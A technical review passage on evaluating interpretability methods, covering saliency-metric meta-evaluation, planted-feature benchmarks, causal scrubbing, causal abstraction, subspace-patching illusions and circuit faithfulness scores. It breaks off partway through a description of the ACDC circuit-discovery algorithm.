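*An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) applied 14 metrics to nine saliency methods and three dummy maps that ignore the network: random noise, an edge detector, and a smooth blob in the middle of the image. Pixel flipping and a similar metric that removes patches ranked the methods in much the same order on CIFAR-10, with a Kendall's tau of 0.79. But in tests with ResNet-50, both ranked random noise highly, so their agreement may not mean that either metric is reliable.

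No faithfulness metric ranked all three dummies near the bottom for every network and data set. One metric ranked the blob best on one data set and worst on another. The random map also did well on the randomization test, as Binder and colleagues had predicted.

The replacement color also affected whether metrics agreed. The correlation between pixel flipping and a metric that adds pixels in order of importance was −0.67 with white replacements and −0.01 with a different replacement. Stassin and colleagues recommend reporting results for several replacements. This shows readers how the results depend on the replacement, but they still have to decide which result to believe.

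### Planting the answer

Dummy maps are certainly bad explanations, but to get certainly good ones, researchers tried to control what a network learns. In an early attempt, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) built data and trained models so that one feature should matter more to one model than to another, then checked whether the attributions reflected the difference.

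In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and colleagues used photographs of dogs and birds in which the background always predicted the animal. Their network could classify the pictures from the background alone, so they took the background to be the correct explanation. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou, Booth and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it was accurate when shown only the background, only the animal, or both, so an attribution map that marked the dog could also have been correct.

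Zhou and colleagues then developed a way to leave the network no choice. In their main experiment with photographs of similar bird species, they did the following:

1. Give every photograph a new label at random, so that nothing in the original picture predicts it.
2. Alter part of each photograph that received the positive label, for example by adding a watermark, blurring it or shifting its hue.
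3. Train a network on the altered data. It can do better than chance only by detecting the alteration.
4. Measure the share of the attribution that falls inside the altered region: the sum of |sᵢ| over the region divided by the sum of |sᵢ| over the whole image, where sᵢ is the score of pixel i.

If an image had four pixels with scores of 3, −1, 0 and 1, and the alteration covered the first two, the altered pixels' share of the total absolute score would be 4/5, or 80%. Zhou and colleagues expected a share close to 100% for a network that relies only on the alteration.

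Of 100 trained networks, 70 reached more than 95% accuracy. None of the five saliency methods tested on these networks consistently placed close to 100% of its scores inside the relevant regions. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% inside regions that covered 40% of the image. Random scores would put about 40% there, so SHAP did better than chance, but the other 31% of its scores fell on irrelevant pixels.

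The region also has to include places where an alteration is missing. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, a network can recognize a negative image by its bare top edge, so marking that edge would be correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore included every area that any of the alterations could affect. The region may still be slightly too narrow for changes of hue or brightness, because a network might detect these by comparing the altered area with its surroundings.

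*AttributionLab* (2023) shows why controlling the data alone may not be enough. In its example, each image had informative objects in the center and near the edge, and a network learned to classify the training images with 100% accuracy while ignoring the central objects. The paper proposes setting the network's weights by hand as well, which makes it certain which features the network uses. However, it acknowledges that evaluating only on designed networks may be biased.

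*FunnyBirds* (2023) uses drawn birds instead of altered photographs. The data set has 50,500 images of 50 invented species, each defined by its beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. Because a program draws the images, a tester can remove a whole beak without leaving a gray patch, which avoids one weakness of deletion tests. Removing a part never turns the bird into another valid species, so a drop in the class score measures how much the network depended on that part. The test does not dictate which parts the network must use.

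A broader objection is that planted cases may not resemble ordinary ones. Tomsett and colleagues had tried generating images with known saliency maps, but they could do this only for very simple models, and the results did not predict what happened with more complex ones. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that tests with planted errors may not transfer to real problems. The network in Zhou and colleagues' main experiment depends on a single strong cue, whereas a network trained on ordinary photographs can combine many weak ones. If a method fails to find the single cue, that is still evidence against it, since this should be one of the easier cases, but success would be harder to generalize.

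### Small and large disturbances

In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) tried to test metrics without a known answer. Their framework, MetaQuantus, disturbs either the image or the network's weights and checks how a metric's results change. The results should hardly change when the disturbance is small enough to leave the predicted class the same, but should change a lot when it is large enough to alter the class.

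MetaQuantus gives each metric four scores between 0 and 1 and averages them. Two scores measure whether the distribution of the metric's values stays similar after a small disturbance and changes after a large one. The other two measure whether a small disturbance preserves the ranking of explanation methods and whether a large one makes the explanations score worse.

When they disturbed the weights of a network trained on ImageNet, pixel flipping scored 0.515 and 1.000 for the distributions, 0.719 for keeping the ranking, and 0.863 for scoring worse, an average of 0.774. Disturbing the images gave 0.623, so its overall score was 0.698. Another faithfulness metric, which removes random groups of pixels and correlates the drop in the network's output with their total relevance, scored only 0.480. Small disturbances often changed how this metric ranked the methods.

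The score for staying similar is easy to misread because it is an average p-value from a statistical test. When two sets of values differ only by chance, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average about 0.5. A metric that small disturbances affect only at random would therefore tend to get about 0.5 on this part of the overall score, and 15 of the 20 values in the ImageNet results lie between 0.4 and 0.6. An overall score well below 1 does not necessarily mean that a metric is bad.

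The requirement for large disturbances is also open to question. MetaQuantus computes a new explanation after the disturbance, and that explanation could be perfectly faithful to the damaged network. A valid faithfulness metric should then score it highly, but MetaQuantus would count the high score as a failure. Hedström and colleagues state that their framework measures reliability and that a reliable metric may still be invalid. Their team included Wojciech Samek, one of the inventors of pixel flipping.

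### Models with edited beliefs

For text, *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposed a more direct measure called diagnosticity, the probability that a metric prefers the more faithful of two explanations. The study used random attributions as the unfaithful explanations, which made the test easy because a metric only had to tell a real attribution from random numbers. According to *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), the 2022 study found that the two ERASER scores, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, did better than other metrics.

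*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) tested metrics with more convincing unfaithful explanations. It studied written explanations from language models, given either after an answer or as reasoning before it (chain of thought). Its testbed, Causal Diagnosticity, uses two edited copies of a model. In one example, the first copy is edited to identify Rihanna as a researcher and the second to identify her as a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but the explanation "She is a researcher" should be faithful only to the first.

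In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava made these edits by adding the false facts to the model's prompt. They tested seven metrics on two models, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, and four tasks. The table shows some results for the fact-checking and object-counting tasks. Choosing at random, with no ties, would score 0.5.

| Metric | What it does | Facts, Qwen | Facts, Gemma | Counting, Qwen | Counting, Gemma |
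| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filler tokens | Replaces the reasoning with dots | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.432 | 0.266 |
| Early answering | Cuts the reasoning short | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.468 | 0.286 |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the reasoning | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.609 | 0.581 |
| Counterfactual edits | Inserts a word in the question and checks whether the explanation mentions it if the answer changes | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

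No metric scored significantly above 0.5 on every task and model. Paraphrasing was the most dependable metric, scoring above 0.5 in all eight comparisons, though significantly so in only five. On multi-step reasoning questions, no metric scored significantly above 0.5.

The zeros largely reflect ties, which the formula counts as failures. The counterfactual edits metric can only return "faithful" or "unfaithful", so it often gives two explanations the same score. When Zaman and Srivastava used a yes-or-no version of the filler tokens metric, its score for facts on Qwen fell from 0.824 to 0.008. Failing to separate the explanations is a real weakness, but these metrics do not systematically score the unfaithful one higher.

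The testbed also depends on whether the edits worked. To check, Zaman and Srivastava compared how predictable each explanation was to the edited model, expecting the faithful one to be more predictable. It was in nearly all cases for facts, but in fewer than half for a task about analogies between cities and countries. This casts doubt on the supposedly correct answers for that task and on the study's highest score, 0.939, for a metric that compares the input words that affect the answer with those that affect the explanation.

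Even the success on facts is questionable, since choosing the more predictable explanation would have beaten all seven metrics on that task, probably because the false fact was in the prompt. A metric could do well on the task by detecting which fact the model had just read, without measuring how the model reached its answer.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a theorem about attribution methods, not metrics, but it bears on the use of axioms to choose between explanations. The theorem covers methods with two popular properties, completeness and linearity, which integrated gradients and SHAP both have. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions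 of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

Suppose two models each take one input x, with a baseline of 0 and an actual input of 2. Model A computes x/2, so its output rises from 0 to 1. Model B's output rises from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 1, then falls by 1 for every further unit, so it is also 1 at x = 2. Completeness requires an attribution of 1 in both cases. But increasing x slightly from 2 raises Model A's output and lowers Model B's, so a user cannot tell from the attribution which way to move x.

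The theorem generalizes this to any two ways a model might behave near an input. Suppose that a user looks only at the attribution and decides which of the two is present. Let specificity be the lowest probability of a correct decision among all models with the first behavior, and sensitivity the lowest among all models with the second. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip gives 0.5 for both, so no rule based on the attribution can guarantee anything better than random guessing.

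The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the input, with some of the baseline outside the neighborhood that the user asks about. It also assumes that the set of possible models includes ones that combine any behavior inside the neighborhood with suitable straight-line pieces outside it, which ordinary neural networks of reasonable size can do. The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every model in the set, so integrated gradients might still work well on the networks that training usually produces.

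Bilodeau and colleagues tested this possibility on eight data sets of tables and images. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. The gradient and other local methods could do better on simple tabular data, but did no better than chance on images. For small enough changes, the gradient provably detects whether the output is sensitive to a feature. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents another impossibility result, for much simpler functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead.

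Bilodeau and colleagues advise deciding what the explanation is for and then querying the model directly. Someone who wants to know whether a higher income would help a loan application can change the income many times and record the model's output each time. This answers the question without an attribution, but only for the incomes they try.

### Conflicting verdicts on the same metric

Meta-evaluation settled some factual points. Tomsett, Barr and Stassin's groups all found that how a metric perturbs the input can change which explanation ranks first, so a ranking based on one perturbation method is not enough. Zhou and colleagues showed experimentally that the network was not forced to rely on a supposed ground truth.

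Meta-evaluation has been less successful at deciding which metric to trust. Pixel flipping had the highest overall score of the ten metrics that Hedström and colleagues tested on ImageNet, but Stassin and colleagues found that it could give random noise a good rank. Both results can be right, because a metric can respond consistently to disturbances and still score a useless map well. Deciding whether to trust pixel flipping therefore requires an argument about what a metric has to do, the same kind of argument researchers were already having about ROAR and randomization tests.

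Some researchers have tried to replace the competing metrics with a common one. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues call the field's evaluation methods "pre-paradigmatic" in *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions* (2025), and propose a metric called Generalised Explanation Faithfulness. It combines existing perturbation tests into a single criterion for how well explanations align with the model, and allows for nonlinear responses in both. They applied it to images, text and tables, and to explanations as different as saliency maps and sparse autoencoders. A common criterion makes results easier to compare, but researchers who reject its definition of alignment have no reason to accept the rankings it produces.

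Decker and Tresp (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Incompatibilities in Evaluation Metrics for Feature Attributions*, note that even different versions of the same metric can lead to inconsistent conclusions. Their index measures how strongly two criteria conflict on a particular image.

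## Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction, 2021 to 2025

Metrics for feature attributions score a ranking of input parts. Researchers who reverse-engineer networks make more detailed claims by describing what each component does, as Wang and colleagues did for the attention heads that complete names in GPT-2 small. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues point out that ablation is good at showing which components matter for a behavior, but not what information each one processes. An explanation that identifies the right heads could therefore pass an ablation test even if it is wrong about what they do.

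The AI safety organization Redwood Research published *Causal Scrubbing*, a series of posts, in 2022. Until then, researchers had mostly designed new checks for each explanation, and anyone judging the result had to understand both the explanation and the network well. Redwood Research wanted a procedure that would automatically turn any precisely stated hypothesis into a test.

### How causal scrubbing works

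A researcher states a hypothesis as two graphs and a mapping between them. One graph shows the network's computation, with a node for each component and an arrow wherever one component's output feeds into another. The other shows a simpler algorithm that the network is hypothesized to follow. The mapping assigns each node of the algorithm to a node of the network. Under the hypothesis, any network node without a counterpart in the algorithm is unimportant.

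It follows from the hypothesis that many activations are interchangeable. If a component only detects whether a number is above 3, its activation for 8 should work just as well when the number is 5. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows, all in the same run:

1. Pick a random reference input and start at the network's output.
2. For each important node that feeds into the output, pick another random input that has the same value as the reference input at the matching node of the algorithm.
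3. Treat that input as the new reference for the node, and repeat step 2 for the nodes that feed into it, back to the network's inputs.
4. For unimportant nodes, use activations from an input picked with no restriction.
5. Compute the output from all these activations and record the loss, which measures how wrong the prediction is. Average over many reference inputs.

If the hypothesis is true, the swaps should not change the average loss. The score compares the scrubbed loss with the network's original loss and with its loss when the correct answers are shuffled at random:

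performance recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − original loss)

Other researchers, including Wang and colleagues, had replaced activations with zeros or averages. Redwood Research argued that this tests the wrong claim, because people who call a component unimportant usually mean that its output contains no information relevant to the task, not that the network would work equally well without it. Causal scrubbing instead replaces an activation with one from another input, which keeps the usual range and variation and loses only the connection to the current input.

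### A network small enough to scrub by hand

Suppose a network reads three numbers, each equally likely to be 1, 2, 5 or 6, and should answer "yes" if the first or the second is above 3. Node A outputs 1 if the first number is above 3, and 0 otherwise. Nodes B and C do the same for the second and third numbers. The output node ignores C and answers "yes" if A or B is 1, so the network is always right. The true hypothesis describes A and B correctly and leaves out C. The false hypothesis is the same except that A supposedly detects whether the first number is odd.

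For the reference input 5, 1, 2, the correct answer is "yes". Under the true hypothesis, A's activation can come from any input that starts with a number above 3, such as 6, 2, 5, so A is still 1. B's activation can come from any input whose second number is 3 or less, so B is still 0. C's activation can come from any input. The answer is still "yes", and the same reasoning works for every other reference input, so the true hypothesis scores 100%.

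Under the false hypothesis, A's activation can come from any input that starts with an odd number. Half of these start with 1, which makes A equal to 0, and the network then wrongly answers "no". Over all inputs, A is wrong half the time. This matters only when B is 0, which is also half the time, so the error rate is 25%. With shuffled answers it would be 37.5%, because the network and the answer key would each independently give "yes" three-quarters of the time. The score is (37.5 − 25) / 37.5, or 33%. The hypothesis gets some credit for being right about B. If it were wrong about B in the same way, it would score 0%.

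### Balanced parentheses

Redwood Research tried causal scrubbing on a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced, as in (()) but not )(. The researchers had already studied the network by hand and believed that it relied mostly on three attention heads. They thought two of the heads check that the string starts with an open parenthesis and has as many open as closed parentheses, while the third checks that the nesting depth never goes below zero.

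| Hypothesis | Performance recovered |
| --- | --- |
| The three heads have these roles | 93% |
| The same, plus where the two counting heads get their information | 88% |
| The same, plus where the depth head gets its information | 84% |
| All of these claims together | 72% |

The score fell as the hypothesis became more detailed, because each added detail permits more swaps. The most detailed version combined activations from up to 51 different inputs in a single answer. An early version, in which the counting heads compared only the numbers of open and closed parentheses, scored 88%. Adding the check on the first parenthesis raised the score to 93%, but the researchers could not have told from the 88% alone that a step was missing.

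These percentages also make the scrubbed network look better than it was. The loss with shuffled answers was 4.30, because the network was very confident and confident wrong answers greatly increase the loss, so a score of 72% still corresponds to a loss of about 1.2. Ignoring the strings and always predicting a 26% chance of "balanced", the true share in the data, would give a loss of only 0.57. The researchers conceded that they should have reported this comparison. They still considered the explanation meaningful because they expected the scrubbed network to do much better than the constant guess once its overconfidence was corrected.

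### Induction heads

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* (2022) tested a better-known explanation. Induction heads are attention heads that help a language model continue repeated text. If "Dursley" appeared earlier and the text now ends in "Durs", an induction head attends to the earlier "ley" and makes it a likely next token (a word or piece of a word). According to the standard explanation, a head in the layer below records at each position which token came just before it. The induction head then finds the position whose record matches the current token and copies the token at that position.

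The researchers tested this on a two-layer model with eight heads per layer, using text in which such copying tends to help. Giving the induction heads activations from unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The score was the share of this 0.053 gap that a hypothesis recovered, so it can't be compared with the scores for the parentheses. The standard explanation recovered 35%. Its claims recovered more when tested one at a time: 90% for what the head copies, 79% for the records, and 51% for what the head matches against them.

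The researchers then revised the hypothesis four times:

| Hypothesis | Performance recovered |
| --- | --- |
| Standard explanation | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 62% |
| Also lets the matching use the last three tokens | 76% |
| Leaves the previous-token head and three other first-layer heads unscrubbed | 91% |
| Scrubs them again, but treats those three as if they attended only to the current token | 86% |

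The researchers preferred the final version, which scored 86%, to the one that scored 91%, because the latter left heads unscrubbed and so included no claim about what those heads do. The 86% is weaker evidence than the same score on a first attempt would have been, since the researchers had used earlier scores to guide their revisions.

When Redwood Research described the experiment to some of the original researchers and asked them to guess the score, their guesses were roughly right. They had evidently not regarded the simple explanation as complete, so the 35% does not show that they misunderstood induction heads.

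### False hypotheses that pass

Redwood Research warned from the start that causal scrubbing can accept a false or incomplete hypothesis. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) looked for such cases using small programs whose workings they knew. The method did well in their first experiment, in which a program added four digits in a fixed order and the researchers tested all 24 possible orders as hypotheses. Orders equivalent to the true one had a loss of about zero, and the loss grew as more of the steps were wrong.

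In other cases, a false hypothesis scored 100% because its errors canceled out. One program was supposed to add up a list of numbers ending in either +1 or −1, but it always added 2 too many, so its average error was 2. The false hypothesis was that the program ignored the last number. Scrubbing therefore replaced this number at random:

- In a quarter of cases, −1 replaced +1, which canceled the program's mistake and left an error of 0.
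- In another quarter, +1 replaced −1, which doubled the error to 4.
- In the remaining half, the number stayed the same and so did the error of 2.

The average was still 2, so the hypothesis recovered all of the performance. This cancellation can happen only when the program makes mistakes, since scrubbing cannot improve on a perfect answer. Scheurer and colleagues therefore advised caution with networks that perform poorly and recommended checking the loss on each input.

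In the discussion of their article, one critic proposed comparing the scrubbed network's outputs directly with the original network's, instead of comparing the two networks' average losses. A defender of the averages replied that this would penalize an explanation for failing to reproduce random noise, which is irrelevant to someone who only wants to know why the network does well on average. The critic answered that a component with no net effect on one data set may be crucial on another. Which comparison is better depends on whether the explanation has to predict the network's behavior on new data.

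Another proposal was to let an adversary choose the most damaging swaps that the hypothesis permits. Results from the parenthesis network had already shown why this might be needed. When the researchers made one hypothesis more specific by drawing parts of an activation from separate inputs, its score rose from 77% to 84%, although the extra swaps should have made the test harder to pass. They concluded that the separate samples had obscured a signal that the hypothesis failed to explain. An adversary could have drawn all the parts from one input, which would have brought the score back to 77%.

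A vague hypothesis can pass without any cancellation. For the toy network, a researcher could draw a single node that computes whether the first or second number is above 3. This hypothesis would score 100% without explaining how the network gets its answer. Scheurer and colleagues give the example of a network that sorts lists. The hypothesis "this part sorts the list" passes whichever sorting method the network uses, and a reader may wrongly assume the most familiar one. Researchers can avoid this problem by spelling out the steps of one method, because the hypothesis would then fail on a network that uses another, but more specific hypotheses usually score lower.

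The test also cannot distinguish between properties that always occur together in the data. If every number in the toy data were 2 or 5, "odd" and "above 3" would pick out the same numbers, and the false hypothesis would score 100%. A hypothesis can also get an inflated score by leaving something out. Some networks have components that suppress a rule of thumb where it does not apply. On data where the rule always applies, these components only hurt performance, so a hypothesis that omits them can seem to explain everything.

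### Why researchers stopped using it

Redwood Research never set a passing score for causal scrubbing. A few months after starting the experiments, one of the authors wrote in the discussion of *Causal Scrubbing* that they had been wrong to think they knew how to interpret the scores. A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct, but at 20% or 50% the explanation could be either mostly right with some details missing or too incomplete to be useful. Redwood Research also acknowledged an inconsistency in its approach. The method permits only swaps that should make no difference if the hypothesis is true, yet the researchers were willing to accept hypotheses that lost some performance.

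Another participant in the discussion of Scheurer and colleagues' article worried that the method was too strict about what counts as a circuit. An author replied that anyone who proposes a structure is committed to its predictions, so a failed prediction is a problem for the hypothesis. The same author regretted having presented causal scrubbing as a test of hypotheses, because it computes one very demanding prediction and false hypotheses can make true predictions.

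Causal scrubbing also has practical problems. The algorithm visits a node once for every path from that node to the output, so in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the size of the hypothesis. It also needs other inputs that share the relevant property. A hypothesis about texts with a certain name at three exact positions may be untestable because the data contain only one such text. The basic version requires exact matches, so it cannot swap activations for two inputs that are nearly equal on a continuous scale.

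In 2022, Redwood Research expected causal scrubbing to be a big part of its future interpretability work, but it abandoned interpretability research a few months later. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, wrote in a later review of the project that the results on induction heads, followed by what he called mediocre results on Wang and colleagues' circuit, had convinced the team that explanations of realistic networks were not very faithful and were unlikely to become so. To test that circuit, Variengien had scrubbed every attention head outside it and left intact the layers that the original paper had not studied.

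Shlegeris suspected that other researchers did not take up the method for these reasons:

- It is somewhat annoying to implement.
- It makes explanations look bad (in his opinion, because they are), so researchers have little incentive to get it working.
- The field was not very focused on checking whether its explanations were faithful, and Redwood Research had failed to persuade many people that a low score meant an important failure.

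This is Shlegeris's opinion, not a survey of the people who chose not to use the method. A colleague agreed that the low scores were part of the reason, but noted that researchers had used causal scrubbing on many toy models with decent success. For example, an explanation of how one small network does modular arithmetic had held up well. Shlegeris concluded that researchers should judge their methods by performance on practical tasks and give up on faithfulness metrics.

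### Interchange interventions

A group based mainly at Stanford began developing a similar test, causal abstraction, before Redwood Research's work. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, an early version appeared in 2020, and Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed the theory in 2021 and 2022, building on Beckers and Halpern's work on when one causal model is a simplified version of another. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a theoretical foundation for all work on finding understandable algorithms inside networks.

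In causal abstraction, as in causal scrubbing, the researcher proposes an algorithm and matches its variables to parts of the network. The researcher then tests this with an interchange intervention, which replaces a part's activation with its activation on another input and makes the corresponding change in the algorithm. The network passes if its new output matches the algorithm's.

In one task these researchers use, the network sees two pairs of items and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A proposed algorithm for this task checks whether the left pair matches, then whether the right pair does, and compares the two results. For the input K K, L M, only the left pair matches, so the answer is "no". In a second input, P Q, R R, the left pair doesn't match. If the researcher copies the left pair's result from the second input into the first, neither pair counts as matching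 and the algorithm's answer becomes "yes". If a group of neurons stores whether the left pair matches, copying their activations in the same way should also change the network's answer to "yes". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such trials in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

Causal scrubbing swaps activations that should be equivalent under a hypothesis and checks whether the network's performance is preserved. Interchange interventions can also swap activations that should differ, in which case the hypothesis predicts a particular new answer. The methods also score hypotheses differently, since causal scrubbing never compares the network's output with that of the proposed algorithm. Researchers who compared the methods in the discussion of Redwood Research's article found them similar in spirit. They knew of hypotheses on which the methods disagree,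 but were unsure how often this happens or how much it matters.

### Learned alignments

Interchange interventions can test only the alignments between algorithm and network that researchers propose. The Stanford researchers acknowledged that they could miss real structure by testing the wrong alignments. Finding the right alignment is also harder than choosing a set of neurons for each variable, because a network may spread one variable over many neurons and use each neuron for several variables.

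In 2023, Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search, which learns the alignment. It rotates the activation space, swaps in some of the rotated coordinates from another input, and rotates back. Suppose two neurons store one variable in their sum and another in their difference. On the current input their activations are (3, 1), so the sum is 4 and the difference is 2. On another input they are (2, 6), so the sum is 8. To change only the first variable, the researcher sets the sum to 8 and keeps the difference at 2. This gives (5, 3), which swapping whole neurons could not produce.

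The search starts with an arbitrary rotation and adjusts it until the network's answers after the swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. The accuracy is harder to interpret because researchers fit the alignment to the same measure they use to judge it. They test the alignment on new examples, but a flexible enough search might still find a way to control the network's answers that the network does not normally use.

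### The dispute over subspace patching

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen. They studied activation patching, another name for replacing an activation with one from a different input, in the case where researchers patch only one direction in the space of activations. If a component has activations act_A and act_B on two inputs, and v is a direction of length 1, then patching from A into B gives

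patched activation = act_B + (p_A − p_B) v

where p_A and p_B measure how far each activation extends along v. If the output changes as expected, it is tempting to conclude that the network stores the variable in direction v.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first differs between inputs A and B, but later parts of the network ignore it. The second affects the output but is the same for both inputs. Let act_A = (1, 0) and act_B = (−1, 0), and let v be the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. The projections onto v, p_A and p_B, differ by √2, so patching B along v with the value from A gives (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). The second coordinate is now 1, a value it has on neither input, and the output changes as a result. Copying the whole activation from A would not have changed the output, because only the ignored coordinate would have changed.

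Makelov and colleagues described an interpretability illusion in which a patch works by activating a pathway that is normally dormant. One case was in the GPT-2 small circuit for completing names. Distributed alignment search found a direction in one layer that seemed to store the position of a name, although Wang and colleagues had argued that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in factual recall experiments and connected it to a method of editing facts in language models. An edit can work by activating a dormant pathway, so a successful edit does not show that the network stored the fact in the edited weights.

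They still accepted patching along a direction in some cases. In the same name-completion task, they also found a direction that stored a name's position and confirmed its role with further experiments on how the network used it. They argued that illusions are less likely in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer of a transformer adds its output.

The arithmetic allows another interpretation. In the example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) both distinguish A from B, and their effects on the output cancel. On this view, v does carry the variable, and patching v alone disrupts this cancellation. Makelov and colleagues conceded that this was possible in principle but thought it implausible, because their results suggested that such a direction exists in nearly every layer of a certain type between two components that pass information to each other.

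Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, published a reply in 2024. They argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad because it also covers intuitive explanations that researchers would want to keep. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their alignments. The objection to the definition has some merit, because almost any direction can be split into a part that later layers ignore and a part that they use, so the split itself is not a sign of an error. A direction becomes suspicious when the part that later layers use hardly varies between normal inputs, as in the example. Researchers cannot tell from the numbers alone whether two effects that always cancel are part of the network's mechanism, since both descriptions predict the same outputs.

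### Fitting an algorithm to a random network

Rotations are a limited kind of alignment because they only mix coordinates linearly, whereas the general definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without a restriction on the map, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task, which makes the test uninformative.

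The theorem assumes that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps. Every layer must also keep enough information to identify the input and be able to lead to every possible output. Roughly, an unrestricted map can then recover the original input from an activation, compute whatever the algorithm requires, and output a new activation that produces the required answer. Because the map can do this computation itself, the network's own method hardly matters.

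The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues tested this by training small reversible neural networks as maps. On the task with two pairs, they first reproduced an earlier finding that the accuracy of linear maps fell in the last of the network's three layers. This had looked like evidence about where the network stores its intermediate results. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The nonlinear maps also reached more than 80% accuracy on networks with random weights.

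The next experiment tested name completion in Pythia, a family of language models. The proposed algorithm identifies which of two orders the names appear in and uses that to choose the answer. The two smallest models, with 31 and 70 million weights, never learned the task, but nonlinear maps could still align them with the algorithm. The alignment was also 100% accurate on untrained models of every size, which must have been due to the maps because those models had learned nothing.

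Alignment failed for one deliberately odd algorithm, which copies the first item and does everything else in a single step. Accuracy stayed around 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues attributed this to the limited size of their maps, because the information seemed to be present in the network.

The theorem no longer applies if the maps are restricted to linear ones. In the largest Pythia model tested, with 410 million weights, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own progress in learning the task, while the most complex maps were nearly perfect from the start. But the restriction is justified only if the network stores the relevant variables linearly, and there is evidence that networks store some variables in other ways, so a linear test could reject a correct algorithm. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests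 that they had partly learned the task themselves.

Sutter and colleagues compare this to the earlier dispute over how complex a probe should be. They found no principled way to decide how complex a map should be, and recommend linear maps when researchers have reason to expect that the model stores information linearly. Testing the map on unfamiliar inputs is a further safeguard. A learned nonlinear map had low accuracy when the test sentences contained only names that had not appeared in training.

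## Faithfulness scores for circuits, 2022 to 2026

Most researchers who study circuits use a simpler test than causal scrubbing. They ablate everything outside the circuit, measure how much of the network's behavior remains, and call the result the circuit's faithfulness.

### Three criteria for one circuit

Wang and colleagues scored their name-completion circuit by logit difference. A logit is the raw score a network gives a candidate word before converting scores to probabilities. The logit difference is the correct name's logit minus the other name's. Let F be the average logit difference over many sentences. For the whole network M, F(M) was 3.56.

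To run the circuit C alone, they replaced every other attention head's output with its average over sentences that had the same wording but three unrelated names. These averages preserve the information that a name comes next and remove the information about which name occurs twice. They then set three criteria, where C∖K means the circuit with the set of heads K also ablated:

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
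- **Completeness:** |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every subset K of the circuit.
- **Minimality:** for every head v in the circuit, there should be a set K of other heads for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

Completeness tests for redundancy. Suppose a network contains two identical sub-circuits and works as long as either one does. Each is perfectly faithful by itself, but an explanation that includes only one is missing half the mechanism. Ablating that sub-circuit exposes the gap, because the network still works when nothing in the explanation remains. Minimality also accounts for redundancy. If the explanation includes both sub-circuits, removing a head from one has an effect only when K includes the other.

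The circuit's faithfulness gap was 0.46, or 13% of the full network's score F(M) of 3.56, so it kept 87% of the network's performance. Every head passed the minimality test, some with an effect of only about 1% of F(M). Completeness was harder to check, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps. But a search that added heads one at a time to maximize the gap reached 3.09, almost as large as F(M), so the circuit failed the completeness test, the hardest of those proposed with it.

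Faithfulness alone would have favored a simpler version of this circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that work against the correct name. Its gap was only 0.1, but tests on random subsets easily showed that it was incomplete.

Wang and colleagues also predicted from the circuit that repeating both names would cause errors if the network finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the network gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated John's name once more instead, the rate was 0.4%. They conceded that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

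### Search algorithms and their answer key

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the slowest part of this work. Their algorithm, ACDC, treats the network as a graph whose edges carry signals between components. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges. ACDC starts at the output and works backward:

1. Replace the signal on one edge with the signal from a corrupted prompt, a similar text that does not call for the behavior.
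2. Measure the KL divergence, which is how far the output probabilities have moved from the intact network's.
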